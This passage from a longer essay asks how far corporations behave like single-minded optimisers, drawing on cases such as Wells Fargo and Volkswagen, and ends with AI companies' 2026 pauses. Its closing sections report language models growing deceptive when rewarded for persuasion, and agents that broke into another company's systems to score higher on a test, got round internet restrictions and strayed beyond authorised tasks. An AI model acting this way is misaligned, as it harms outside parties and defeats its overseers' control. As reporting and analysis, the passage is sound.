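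Members who see what the organisation is doing and object to it may leave. Suppose an insurance company has 100 clerks, and 20 of them dislike refusing late claims so much that they leave within a year. The company hires 20 replacements from the same population, so about four of them will feel the same way. If those four also leave and are replaced, only about one of the 100 clerks will be an objector. This can happen without anyone changing their mind and without managers trying to get rid of objectors. Such departures are one reason why, as the Wolf Report observes, an organisation keeps its character as well as its name even if every original member leaves.

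This sorting works badly if the objectors have rare skills or if they all leave at once. It is also unclear how much of an organisation's conduct sorting explains, since a job may also change how people behave. Alain Cohn, Ernst Fehr and Michel André Maréchal tried to separate the two effects in "Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry" (2014). They asked 128 employees of a large international bank to toss a coin ten times in private and report the results, with about $20 at stake on each toss. Beforehand, some answered questions about their work at the bank and others about everyday matters such as television.

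Bankers who had answered the everyday questions reported winning 51.6% of their tosses, close to chance. Those who had been thinking about their jobs reported 58.2%, so some of them must have lied. The researchers assigned the questions at random, so hiring can't explain the difference. The same person might be less honest as a banker than at home.

But the result may not apply to banks in general. Zoe Rahwan, Erez Yoeli and Barbara Fasolo (2019) ran the test with bankers in the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region, and found no significant effect. They suggested that the results differed because banks have different cultures. Cohn and his colleagues replied that after the publicity about the first study, the banks that agreed to take part may have been unusual. Both explanations are plausible, and both could be true. There is decent evidence that staff at one bank cheated more when they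 had their jobs in mind, but no good reason to assume the same of bankers elsewhere.

### Rules in software

All the means described so far leave the member able to refuse, though she may lose money, her manager's goodwill or her job if she does. The coded policies that Hillis complained of take that choice away from the insurance clerk. The company also loses some information. An attentive manager may conclude that a rule is bad if clerks keep waiving it, but sees perfect compliance when they can't.

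But software acts on what people type into it. A clerk who can't override the deadline may still be able to enter the wrong date of arrival. Holmström saw something similar in his first job, as a mathematician at the Finnish conglomerate Ahlstrom. Headquarters had built a huge planning model to decide which factories should receive investment, and sent him to collect the data. The factory managers wanted to know which numbers would make the model favour their own plans. After some months he recommended abandoning the project.

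Discretion may also move from officials to the people who design their systems. Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, in "From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies" (2002), described how Dutch agencies had automated decisions about student grants and traffic fines. Officials no longer weighed up individual cases, but the system designers had to decide how to turn a vague law into exact rules. A designer who sets the deadline at fourteen days has more power over late claims than any clerk had, because her choice applies to all of them. She is also a member of the organisation, and she makes that choice using her own judgement, since nobody has coded it in advance.

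### The choices that members keep

Long before this, the political scientist Michael Lipsky had argued in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) that teachers, police officers, welfare workers and other junior officials who deal with the public directly rely heavily on their own judgement. Their rules are often too numerous or too vague to settle a case, their supervisors can't watch them, and they have more cases than they can handle properly. They therefore have to decide for themselves whom to help first, which offences to overlook and how hard to look for a reason to say yes. In Lipsky's view, these decisions add up to the policy that the public gets, even if the legislature intended something different.

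Lipsky's officials also used their discretion to make their own work easier, by favouring clients who were likely to do well or making others wait until they gave up. This suggests that members won't reliably soften an organisation's conduct. But it also counts against the idea that they simply carry out the organisation's goals, since an official who makes claimants wait so that she can go home on time is pursuing a goal of her own.

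Some members go further and tell outsiders what their organisation is doing. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, in "Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?" (2010), examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies and found that employees had exposed about a sixth of them. In 82% of the cases where the employee was publicly named, the employee reported being fired, leaving under pressure or having their duties significantly changed. The study is evidence both that members keep a conscience and that organisations punish them for acting on it.

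Quitting is safer, at least for people who can find other work, but it tends to have less effect. The economist Albert Hirschman warned in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the people who care most about an organisation's decline may be the first to leave, which removes the people who would have complained. The insurance company with one objector left among its 100 clerks is an example. A resignation harms an organisation most when the member is hard to replace or others follow.

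The claim that members serve as agents of the system is most accurate for people who do a small part of the work, whose output a manager can easily check, and whom the organisation could replace within a week, such as the warehouse man and the call handler. Even they have not necessarily adopted the firm's goals, and in most cases they probably just don't mind them. The claim is weaker for Lipsky's officials and for professionals such as the engineer who tests the heaters, because employers depend on their judgement and can't measure it. Software may bring some of these officials and professionals closer to the warehouse man's position.

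Senior executives are harder to classify. They have more discretion than anyone else in the organisation and can change the rules that bind clerks. They have also spent decades competing for promotions, which went to those who did what the organisation rewards. An executive who rose this way may pursue the firm's goals sincerely, without being made to.

An organisation doesn't need every member's cooperation. If one warehouse worker refuses to move the pallets, his supervisor can ask another. Refusal becomes a serious obstacle when it spreads, and Milgram's results suggest that it can spread quickly. When two fellow teachers refused, only four people in forty carried on to the end.

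## What corporations pursue, and how consistently

People who compare corporations with machines usually assume that a corporation's goal is profit. Rowland (2005), in *Corporate Cyborgs*, describes the business corporation as a self-regulating machine that has come to control the people who nominally manage it. He attributes its misconduct to corporations and humans being different species with different goals. The comparison with the paperclip machine relies on a similar assumption, that a corporation always wants more of one thing and pursues it fairly consistently.

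### What the law requires

People who think the law obliges corporations to maximise profit usually cite the Michigan Supreme Court's *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (1919). By the summer of 1916 the Ford Motor Company had a surplus of almost $112 million and couldn't make cars fast enough to meet demand. Henry Ford, who owned 58% of the shares, decided to pay no more special dividends for the time being and cut the price of a car from $440 to $360. The court reckoned that the company gave up at least $48 million a year by cutting the price. Ford said he wanted to employ more people and help them build up their homes, and the judges gathered from his testimony that he thought the company had made too much money. The brothers John and Horace Dodge, who owned a tenth of the shares, sued.

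The court held that a business corporation exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders", and that directors may choose only how to pursue that end. It ordered Ford to pay a special dividend of about $19 million but refused to stop the company's expansion plans, because a bigger business might be more profitable later and "judges are not business experts".

Legal scholars disagree about how much the case proves. Rhee (2023) calls the famous sentence about profit a gratuitous remark, and an article in Financial History (2022) denies that the decision made profit maximisation the directors' guide. Roe (2021) points out that Ford had business reasons for his policy: he had a very profitable monopoly to protect and needed a lot of cash for his new River Rouge factory. On that reading, Ford was at least partly seeking profit while presenting himself as a philanthropist, and the court accepted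 his account.

The Delaware Court of Chancery was firmer in *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), and its view matters because most large American companies are registered in Delaware. The website craigslist let people post most classified ads free, and its controlling shareholders, Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster, wanted it to stay that way after their deaths. They adopted a "poison pill", a plan to issue very cheap new shares if anyone built up a large stake. This made it hard for eBay, which owned 28% of craigslist, to sell its shares in one block. The judge said he admired the two men's wish to serve communities, but he struck the plan down because they had chosen to run a for-profit company and had accepted eBay's money, so they had to promote the company's value for its shareholders. "The 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that," he wrote. He added that nobody could have objected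 if the two men had been the only shareholders affected.

In practice, directors who keep quiet about such motives have a great deal of freedom. Under the business judgement rule, courts presume that directors were informed and acted in good faith and in the company's interests. Unless a shareholder can rebut that presumption, a decision stands if it has any rational business purpose. A board may therefore raise wages, give to charity or keep its prices low, provided it can explain how shareholders might eventually benefit. Newmark and Buckmaster lost partly because they made no serious attempt to show that their culture was good for profits. A board seems to run a much greater risk by announcing that it doesn't care about profit than by making less profit than it could.

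The U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014), a case about family-owned companies that objected on religious grounds to covering certain contraceptives in their employees' health insurance. The majority remarked that corporate law does not require a company to pursue profit at the expense of everything else, and that many companies don't. A company may, for example, spend more on pollution control than the law requires if its owners agree. The majority also noted that over half the states had created the "benefit corporation", a legal form for companies that aim to both make a profit and benefit the public. These remarks don't settle what directors owe to shareholders who disagree with them, which is a matter of state law.

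So the law gives directors a duty to shareholders, who are mostly people or funds that invest on people's behalf, but it doesn't give the corporation a goal of its own. This supports the commenter who said that "make money for Apple" is a roundabout way of saying "make money for Apple's owners". The law also enforces the duty loosely, so if companies are relentless about money, most of the pressure must come from elsewhere, such as competitors, executive pay or the targets that managers set for their staff.

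### From a sales target to false accounts

Wells Fargo's staff opened unwanted accounts to raise a number that had begun as part of a sensible plan. From 1998 the bank focused on selling more products to existing customers, such as a credit card and a mortgage to someone with a current account. It publicly promised to start with what the customer needed, but needs are hard to count, so it counted accounts and products per household. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the bank published this "cross-sell metric" from at least 2000 and cited its steady growth to investors as proof that the strategy was working.

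Managers then turned the strategy into sales goals for branch staff. Six products added the same amount to the metric whether a customer used all six or used two and didn't know about the other four. The second case was easier to produce. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion*, a 2020 summary of what the bank admitted, describes how employees did it. They forged signatures and created PINs to activate debit cards that customers hadn't authorised. They moved customers' money into unauthorised accounts, a practice known inside the bank as "simulated funding". Some replaced customers' contact details with false ones, partly so that the bank couldn't reach those customers for its satisfaction surveys. Staff undermined the surveys to keep the metric rising, though the bank might have learned from them that the metric no longer reflected the products customers used.

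The CFPB (2016), the American consumer finance regulator, published the bank's estimate of how many false deposit accounts were opened between May 2011 and July 2015. Mortgage Daily reported the equivalent figures for credit cards.

| | Possibly unauthorised | Number that incurred fees | Total fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit accounts | 1,534,280 | about 85,000 | about $2 million |
| Credit-card applications | 565,443 | about 14,000 | $403,145 |

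The fees come to a little over a dollar per account. NAFCU's *Wells Fargo to pay $185M; 5,300 fired* (2016) reported that the bank paid $185 million in penalties over the accounts and dismissed 5,300 employees. The bank later raised its estimate to about 3.5 million accounts over a longer period. In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred it from growing beyond its existing size, a restriction that lasted until 2025, and in 2020 the bank paid the $3 billion.

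The federal prosecutor Nick Hanna said that Wells Fargo had traded its reputation for short-term profits. The false accounts raised the metric, but the table suggests that they brought in little profit. The bank may have earned more from real products that staff pressed on people who didn't need them. The SEC, which regulates American securities markets, found that the bank had misled its investors about this strategy from 2012 to 2016, so the people it deceived included the shareholders for whose benefit it supposedly existed.

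Probably nobody at the top wanted false accounts, but the system did not produce them by itself. People who could have stopped them decided, year after year, to put up with them. The retail division's top managers knew about the practices as early as 2002. In 2004 an internal investigator called the problem a "growing plague", and a year later another said it was "spiraling out of control". The division's leaders kept the sales goals. They told the bank's board that dishonest individuals were causing the trouble, but privately treated it as a normal part of doing business.

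### Whether anyone at Volkswagen chose it

Volkswagen's employees gamed a measure set by the government rather than, as at Wells Fargo, by their own company. American regulators wanted cleaner air and used a car's emissions in a laboratory test as a proxy for it. Volkswagen's software cut emissions only during that test, and on the road some of its diesel cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

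The Wolf Report asks who at Volkswagen would have decided to lie about emissions without an incentive from the organisation. It argues that engineers acting independently had no reason to lie, and that managers would not have told them to commit fraud. The claim about engineers is plausible, since an engineer gains nothing personally from higher nitrogen oxide emissions, but the claim about managers appears to be false. When Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017, it agreed to a statement of facts that describes a meeting in about November 2006. Engineers had objected to the software used to cheat emissions tests, and their objections had reached a senior supervisor. He decided to go ahead and told those present, in effect, not to get caught.

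So at least one person chose the deception after colleagues had warned him about it, though he may not have given much thought to the pollution. Steven Barrett and colleagues estimated in 2015 that the extra emissions from the cars sold in the United States would cause about 59 early deaths, and there is no sign that anyone at the company made such a calculation. Its employees were trying to sell a diesel car that was cheap, economical and able to pass the test, and the deaths were a side effect of how they did it.

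The supervisor may have been good at pursuing profit even though the scandal eventually cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion, because a gamble can be reasonable by the gambler's own standards and still lose. Volkswagen sold the cars for years before researchers at West Virginia University measured some of the cars' emissions on the road and found that they didn't match the test figures.

### Profit that firms leave unclaimed

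In ordinary business, corporations often pass up profits within reach, even though both of these companies broke the law to improve a number.

Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow, in "Uniform Pricing in U.S. Retail Chains" (2019), examined checkout data from more than 22,000 stores in 73 chains of food shops, drugstores and general retailers. Most chains charged nearly the same price for a given product in all their stores, even where one would expect large differences because some stores were in richer districts or had more competitors nearby.

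To estimate what this cost, DellaVigna and Gentzkow measured how strongly customers at each store reacted to price changes. If a 1% rise in price reduces sales by e per cent, and e is greater than 1, then the most profitable price for a product that costs the store c is

price = c × e / (e − 1)

Suppose a jar of sauce costs a chain £1. In a poor district, where shoppers watch prices closely, the price elasticity e might be 3 and the best price £1.50. In a richer district e might be 2 and the best price £2. A chain that charges £1.70 in both districts misses the best price by 20p in one and 30p in the other, but it loses less than 4% of its possible profit on the jar in each, because profit changes slowly near its peak. These small losses add up across a whole chain, and DellaVigna and Gentzkow estimated that the median chain gave up about $16 million a year.

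Uniform prices might be more profitable in the long run than the formula implies, because shoppers might resent paying different prices at different branches, which would hurt the brand. People in the industry mentioned this to DellaVigna and Gentzkow, but they also often mentioned inertia among managers. Differences in average prices between chains were roughly what the formula predicts. Chains therefore seem to set about the right price level for their customers as a whole but fail to adjust it for particular stores.

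An innocent explanation is less plausible for some textile firms near Mumbai. In "Does Management Matter? Evidence from India" (2013), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 17 firms that wove cotton cloth. Consultants from an international firm spent a month diagnosing problems at every plant, then four more months helping managers at the 14 treatment plants adopt better practices. The 6 control plants received only the diagnosis. The consultants recommended 38 practices, most of which were well known, such as maintaining looms before they break down, recording the causes of defects, and tracking how much yarn is in the storeroom.

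The treatment plants increased their use of these practices by about 38 percentage points, compared with 12 in the control plants. Productivity rose by 17% in the treatment plants within the first year, and Bloom and colleagues estimated that annual profits rose by around $300,000 per plant. Even at commercial rates, the advice would have paid for itself in about a year.

The owners had a strong reason to want this money, since the firms belonged to their families. But some had never heard of the practices, and others didn't believe they would help. Competitors hadn't driven these firms out of business because tariffs kept out foreign cloth and the better-run firms grew slowly, since their owners didn't trust anyone outside the family to manage a plant. When several of the same researchers returned about nine years after the trial, the treated plants had dropped roughly half of the practices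 they had adopted, often because a manager had left or the directors were short of time. With only 17 firms, the exact figures are uncertain. But it is hard to describe a firm as a machine for maximising profit if it starts keeping track of its yarn, learns that this is profitable, and later stops.

Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, calls a system "instrumentally efficient" if nobody outside it can find a better strategy for reaching its goals than the one it is following. Corporations often fail this test, as when the consultants near Mumbai found a better strategy. The entry also observes that companies rarely use internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on questions like whether a project will finish on time, and suggests that the forecasts may embarrass overconfident managers. If that is the reason, those managers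 prefer their own comfort to information that would help the company.

### A coalition that settles for good enough

Richard Cyert and James March's *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) offers a theory of such behaviour. It treats a firm as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers and others, who want different things and bargain over what the firm will do. At the heater firm, the sales director wants every model in stock, the production manager wants to make one model for weeks at a time, and the finance director wants the warehouse nearly empty. In Cyert and March's account, unlike the textbook one, nobody works out which combination yields the most profit, because the calculation is too hard and its result would upset at least two of the three.

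A firm turns each demand on it into a target, such as filling 95% of orders from stock or making at least as much profit as last year. Herbert Simon called this "satisficing", which means searching only until you find an option that is good enough. These targets may conflict. The firm deals with them one at a time, so it may fill the warehouse in the spring after customers complain and empty it in the autumn after the bank complains. When it misses a target, it starts looking for better methods, beginning near where the problem appeared. In good years it gives its members more than it needs to keep them, in the form of comfortable budgets or undemanding jobs. Cyert and March called this surplus "slack", and the firm can cut it to survive bad years.

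Wells Fargo's response to its false accounts fits this description well. The problem appeared among branch staff, so the bank looked for the cause there and dismissed thousands of employees. The sales goals were further from where the problem appeared, and the people investigating it were more closely involved with those goals.

Cyert and March made predictions to try to answer the objection that "good enough" can describe any behaviour if the theorist chooses the targets afterwards. They studied how a department in a large store set its prices and wrote down the rules that its buyer seemed to follow. For ordinary goods, the buyer divided the cost by 0.6 and moved to the nearest price ending in 95 cents, so an item costing $12 sold for $19.95. On a fresh sample of 197 items, the rules gave the exact price about 95% of the time, without any information about how much customers wanted the goods.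 This was one department in one store, but the result resembles what DellaVigna and Gentzkow found in 73 chains half a century later.

If Cyert and March are right, a corporation can have goals that differ from those of each member, but these goals resemble the terms of a truce more than the paperclip machine's single objective. They change when the members' bargaining power changes. Where one member has nearly all the power, as Henry Ford did, the company's goals may simply be that member's.

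### How a weak optimiser does harm

A corporation therefore optimises unevenly. It can push very hard on a few numbers it measures and rewards while neglecting the total profit those numbers are supposed to serve. Its members also limit what it will do. Arbital grants that tobacco companies have at times behaved like psychopaths towards the outside world, but points out that they consist entirely of people who would object to being turned into paperclips. Executives who fear prison or want a quiet life will pass up some things that would make their company richer.

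This is somewhat reassuring about extreme outcomes but less so about ordinary ones, because a company can hurt people without finding the best possible strategy. At Wells Fargo, a crude sales target and pressure on thousands of employees to meet it were enough. Employees committed the same fraud millions of times because every branch had the same sales goals, whereas a fraud invented by a single clerk would reach a few dozen customers.

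Poor optimisation can itself cause harm. The chain that charges £1.70 for its jar of sauce in every district would earn the most in the poor one by charging 20p less there. DellaVigna and Gentzkow thought that uniform pricing might significantly raise what poorer households pay relative to richer ones. A Wells Fargo board that cared only about long-run profit, and knew in 2004 what the bank's investigators knew, would have scrapped the sales goals.

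Companies that were better at making money would be safer only if the harm they do eventually costs them money. Opening fake bank accounts earned almost nothing and led to billions in penalties. But cigarettes were profitable for decades while they killed customers, and a more efficient tobacco company with better managers would have sold more of them.

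## How competition limits the choices of leaders

A tobacco executive who decided in 1960 that cigarettes were too deadly to sell could have resigned or tried to close the factories. Either way, people would probably have smoked about as much, because another executive or another company would have supplied them. Some writers conclude from cases like this that competition between corporations determines the outcome, whatever any one corporation decides. On this view, chief executives have little more freedom than the insurance clerk, because anyone who refuses to do something harmful but profitable soon loses her position to someone who will.

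Suppose the heater firm makes £3 on each heater. A cheaper thermostat would save it £2 a heater and cause a few extra house fires that nobody could trace to the part. Its rivals fit the cheaper thermostat and cut their prices by £2. If Amara, Ben and Carol keep the better thermostat and match the new price, they make £1 a heater, and their shareholders may look for other directors. A firm that had been making £1.50 would now lose 50p on every heater, so its directors would have to fit the cheaper part, sell the firm or go bankrupt. But a firm that had been making £10 could keep refusing the cheaper part for years, because it has what Cyert and March called slack, and its directors can spend some of that on a better thermostat.

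### How markets pick survivors

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, the economist Armen Alchian (1950) showed that competition can have this effect even if nobody in the industry is greedy or clever. He argued that "maximise profit" is useless as an instruction because nobody can foresee which of many possible outcomes an action will have. Firms that make a profit still survive and those that make losses disappear, whatever their reasons for acting as they did.

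He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they had picked at random, only one of which had petrol stations. An observer who knew which road had them could predict where people would still be driving the next day, though none of the travellers had planned anything. Similarly, some heater firms might buy the cheap thermostat because its maker is nearby, without knowing about the fires. If those firms grow and the others shrink, most heaters will eventually contain the dangerous part, even though no director decided to accept more fires to save money.

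Economists have often used this argument to defend models in which firms maximise profit with full knowledge of their technology and prices. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) opens with a quotation from Alchian. Alchian himself made a weaker claim, that a firm needs only some profit and has to beat only its actual competitors. He wrote that a race has a winner "even if all the competitors loaf". This is roughly how the textile firms near Mumbai survived without tracking their yarn. It also means that if every heater firm refuses the cheap thermostat, none of them loses anything to the others by refusing.

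Alchian also gave a reason to distrust executives who say they had no choice. He borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who lost the first toss draws level. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A company may likewise last a century by luck, so the survival of a company that cut corners doesn't prove that it had to cut them.

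The economist Sidney Winter objected that Alchian had said too little about how successful behaviour lasts and spreads. If a firm succeeds by luck and does something different the next year, its success has no lasting effect. Winter and Richard Nelson answered in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982) that firms follow routines for most of what they do, such as setting prices, hiring engineers or inspecting thermostats. Much of the knowledge behind these routines is in the habits of people who work together, not in manuals. Routines persist partly because they act as a truce between departments, and nobody wants to reopen the conflict. Firms with profitable routines expand, which spreads those routines, while firms that are doing badly search for new ones, often by copying a rival. Alchian had already suggested that imitation does for firms what heredity does for animals.

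### Working out how fast a trait spreads

The geneticist George Price published an equation in 1970 that shows how much depends on the copying. It applies to anything that varies and grows at different rates, including firms:

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is a trait, such as using the cheap thermostat (1 if a firm uses it, 0 if it doesn't), and w is the factor by which a firm grows. A bar means an average across the industry, and Δ means a change. The first term on the right, the covariance, measures how much firms with the trait outgrow the rest. The second term measures how the trait changes as firms copy it into new factories and staff.

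For example, an industry might have 100 firms of equal size. Fifty use the cheap thermostat and grow by a factor of 1.2, while the other fifty don't use it and stay the same size, a factor of 1.0. Average growth is 1.1. The covariance is the average of w times z, minus the product of their averages, or 0.60 − (1.1 × 0.5) = 0.05. If the copying is perfect, the second term is zero and the trait's average rises by 0.05 / 1.1, from 0.50 to about 0.545. Counting gives the same answer, since firms with the trait now make up 60 of the industry's 110 units.

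If a tenth of the trait disappears in each round of copying, perhaps because some new factory managers buy their thermostats elsewhere, the second term becomes 0.5 × 1.2 × (−0.1) = −0.06, which more than cancels the 0.05. The average falls to about 0.491, even though the firms with the trait are still growing faster.

If the same growth rates continue for many rounds, the results diverge widely:

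| Rounds | No loss | 10% lost each round | 20% lost each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.545 | 0.491 | 0.436 |
| 10 | 0.861 | 0.441 | 0.181 |
| 20 | 0.975 | 0.418 | 0.092 |
| Eventually | 1 | 0.40 | 0 |

With a 10% loss, the cheap thermostat settles at two-fifths of the industry. The table also leaves out imitation by rivals. If one in twenty of the firms without the trait copied it in the first round, the average would rise to about 0.514 despite the 10% loss.

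The equation can also separate competition between firms from competition inside them. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, writes the change in an organisation's average performance as a between-group term plus a within-group term, which may have opposite signs. At Wells Fargo, an employee who met her sales goals with false accounts was presumably safer for a time than an honest colleague who missed hers. Competition within the bank therefore favoured fraud, though it eventually put the bank at a disadvantage against other banks. Competition between firms doesn't always push a firm towards harm, and sometimes it puts a firm at a disadvantage for harm that its internal competition produced.

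### Whether corporations evolve

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, argues in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007) that people who describe corporations as products of evolution have ignored how poorly corporations copy themselves. He accepts that companies compete, die and occasionally produce offspring. But a spin-off resembles its parent only loosely, since much of a company's character comes from its senior people, and "CEOs cannot divide themselves by fission". If a company's great-great-grandchildren no longer resemble it, the effects of selection can't build up for more than four generations.

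In living things, useful changes build up over millions of generations. By Yudkowsky's figures, DNA picks up about one error per hundred million letters in each generation, and a gene that gives a 3% advantage needs 768 generations to spread. A second gene that is useful only in combination with the first can then spread, and repeating this process can eventually produce a complex organ such as an eye. Even if companies copied themselves perfectly, they would be at most ten generations into this process. Yudkowsky compares them to stars. We see more of the stars that burn for a long time, but stars don't pass on their longevity, so we don't expect them to develop intricate organs for saving fuel.

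He concludes that people, not selection, produce nearly all the complicated features of a company. Bankruptcy is a single yes-or-no result that reflects everything the company did. A payroll system depends on thousands of yes-or-no choices, which its designers worked out by thinking.

Readers of the essay replied that companies can copy one another's ideas without having offspring. One cited the economist Eric Beinhocker, who treats the business plan as what evolves, and another answered that ideas get garbled as people pass them on. Companies do pass on documents and software, which can be copied exactly. But a reader who knew manufacturing pointed out that few American firms had adopted statistical quality control decades after it became available. If firms are this slow to copy a profitable method, competition among them will not evolve anything as complex as an eye.

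The most relevant reply, from another commenter, was that selection can have large effects in a single step. His example was a tiny self-replicating machine that loses its off switch. It needs no new parts, and its descendants could soon outnumber all the others. Dropping a safety check is a similar change. Rivals can copy it quickly, and it can remain common in an industry even if companies often fail to retain it. Yudkowsky's objection is therefore a strong argument against the idea that competition has bred corporations into subtle minds, but a much weaker reason to think a director can keep the better thermostat despite competition.

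### Moloch

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander gave the most widely read version of the argument in "Meditations on Moloch" (2014). Moloch is an ancient god to whom parents supposedly sacrificed their children, and Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl* uses the name for whatever makes modern civilisation so cruel. Alexander uses it for a trap that arises when people compete for one thing and one of them finds she can get ahead by giving up something else of value. Her rivals must then give it up too or lose. They all end up in the same relative positions as before, but without what they gave up.

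One example in Scott Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch" is an island of rats that spend their spare time making art. As food runs short, a sect that gives up art to forage leaves more offspring, and after enough generations no rat makes art. A garment manufacturer who would like to pay better wages is in the same position if rivals with lower prices would put him out of business. Nobody has to want these results, and Alexander names the system after a demon, Moloch, to show that no one is in charge of it.

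Alexander also gives four reasons why things aren't already far worse. Resources are sometimes plentiful enough for people to waste them. Cruelty stops being profitable once workers are too exhausted to produce much. A coffee grower has to please both the people who drink the coffee and the people who pick it. And governments, guilds and social customs can punish people who take harmful shortcuts. Alexander thinks new technology may weaken each of these restraints. A grower who finds a poisonous pesticide that customers can't detect no longer needs to protect their health to keep their business, and the heater firms' thermostat is a similar case.

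Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that Alexander seems to assume people are completely selfish, and argues that cooperation can survive if they are only 95% selfish. A little decency could make a large difference where profit margins are comfortable. A few customers who will pay £2 extra for a safer heater may keep one careful firm in business, but only if they know which heater is safer. Competition therefore limits leaders most where profits are thin and the harm is hard to see.

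Batu El and James Zou borrowed the name Moloch for a 2025 experiment in which they trained language models to win over simulated audiences, for example by writing sales pitches. Sales rose by 6.3%, and deceptive marketing rose by 14%. The experiment shows that rewarding models for whatever wins can produce deception that nobody asked for. Language Log's *Moloch's bargain* notes that the same evolutionary pressures apply to AI agents as to people. The experiment doesn't test whether leaders can resist those pressures, though, because no firms or jobs were at stake.

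### The AI companies in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies leading the development of the most capable AI systems, are a good test of the argument because their leaders say publicly that they worry about what they are building. In 2026, both seem to have behaved partly as the argument predicts.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company must have in place as its models become more capable. It used to include a promise to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026, Semafor reported that a new version had dropped this promise, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is what one would expect from the heater example, with a lead in place of a profit margin.

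In July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter saying that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, meaning the use of AI systems to build their successors. The letter had 1,224 signatures, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that many of the signatories he had spoken to didn't want a pause, and that the companies wanted the option of slowing down later with a third party's support. Leo Gao, a signatory at OpenAI, compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction.

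Anthropic's chief executive then made a similar case in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote in September that a commercial "race to the bottom" could make the risks worse, and that companies must improve their models more slowly. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, with access like an employee's, to check whether it follows its stated safety practices. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that even "an extra year or two" would greatly reduce the danger if companies used it well. He added that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

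Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised his company would do the same. Elon Musk, who runs the rival company xAI, agreed with Amodei. However, he thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold what they developed.

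But the companies had also stopped some of their work without any agreement. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models intended for release. This kind of training rewards models for successful actions. The company also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. In September it announced a broader pause after an agent in training got round its internet restrictions. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the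 model hadn't reliably kept within its authorised tasks.

Anthropic said in August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It had already weakened its promise to pause by then, so a company's written policy is a poor guide to what its leaders will do when something alarms them.

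These pauses show that leaders can stop briefly, but they are weaker evidence that a leader could stop for a year. A leading company loses relatively little by pausing for weeks, and AI agents that attack other firms expose their maker to lawsuits and angry customers, so a purely selfish board might have paused too. The two companies also stopped parts of their work within weeks of each other, which reduced what each lost by stopping. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the model before the one it shelved, six days after it restarted its largest run.

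Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), argues that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of AI's builders and the societies that govern it. That would make little sense if competition left them no choice. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue, or a substantial part of its commercial lead, to do what it thought right. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that Anthropic sometimes makes short-term sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that by racing it encourages others to race.

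Amodei also describes how good practices can spread. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Here the imitation Alchian describes spreads restraint, and it depends on the industry's shortage of talented staff. Mowshowitz worries that some recruits may praise the practice only because they want the job.

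### Leaders who can't stop and leaders who won't

A leader who can't stop and a leader who would rather not may give the same speech about competition. They differ in how they would rank the possible outcomes. Suppose two rival companies can each either slow down or race. The table ranks the outcomes for three different chief executives, with 4 as the best:

| | Both slow down | Only the rival slows | Both race | Only she slows |
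|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slows if she trusts her rival to | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Slows only if a rule binds them both | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Prefers the race | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

All three leaders will race if they expect their rival to, so an observer can't tell them apart by their conduct in an ordinary year. The first would slow down too if she had good evidence that the rival had. The second is in the prisoner's dilemma described in Axios's headline. She would gladly sign a binding agreement but would cheat on one that nobody enforced. The third would oppose a binding agreement, or support it only while it seemed unlikely to happen.

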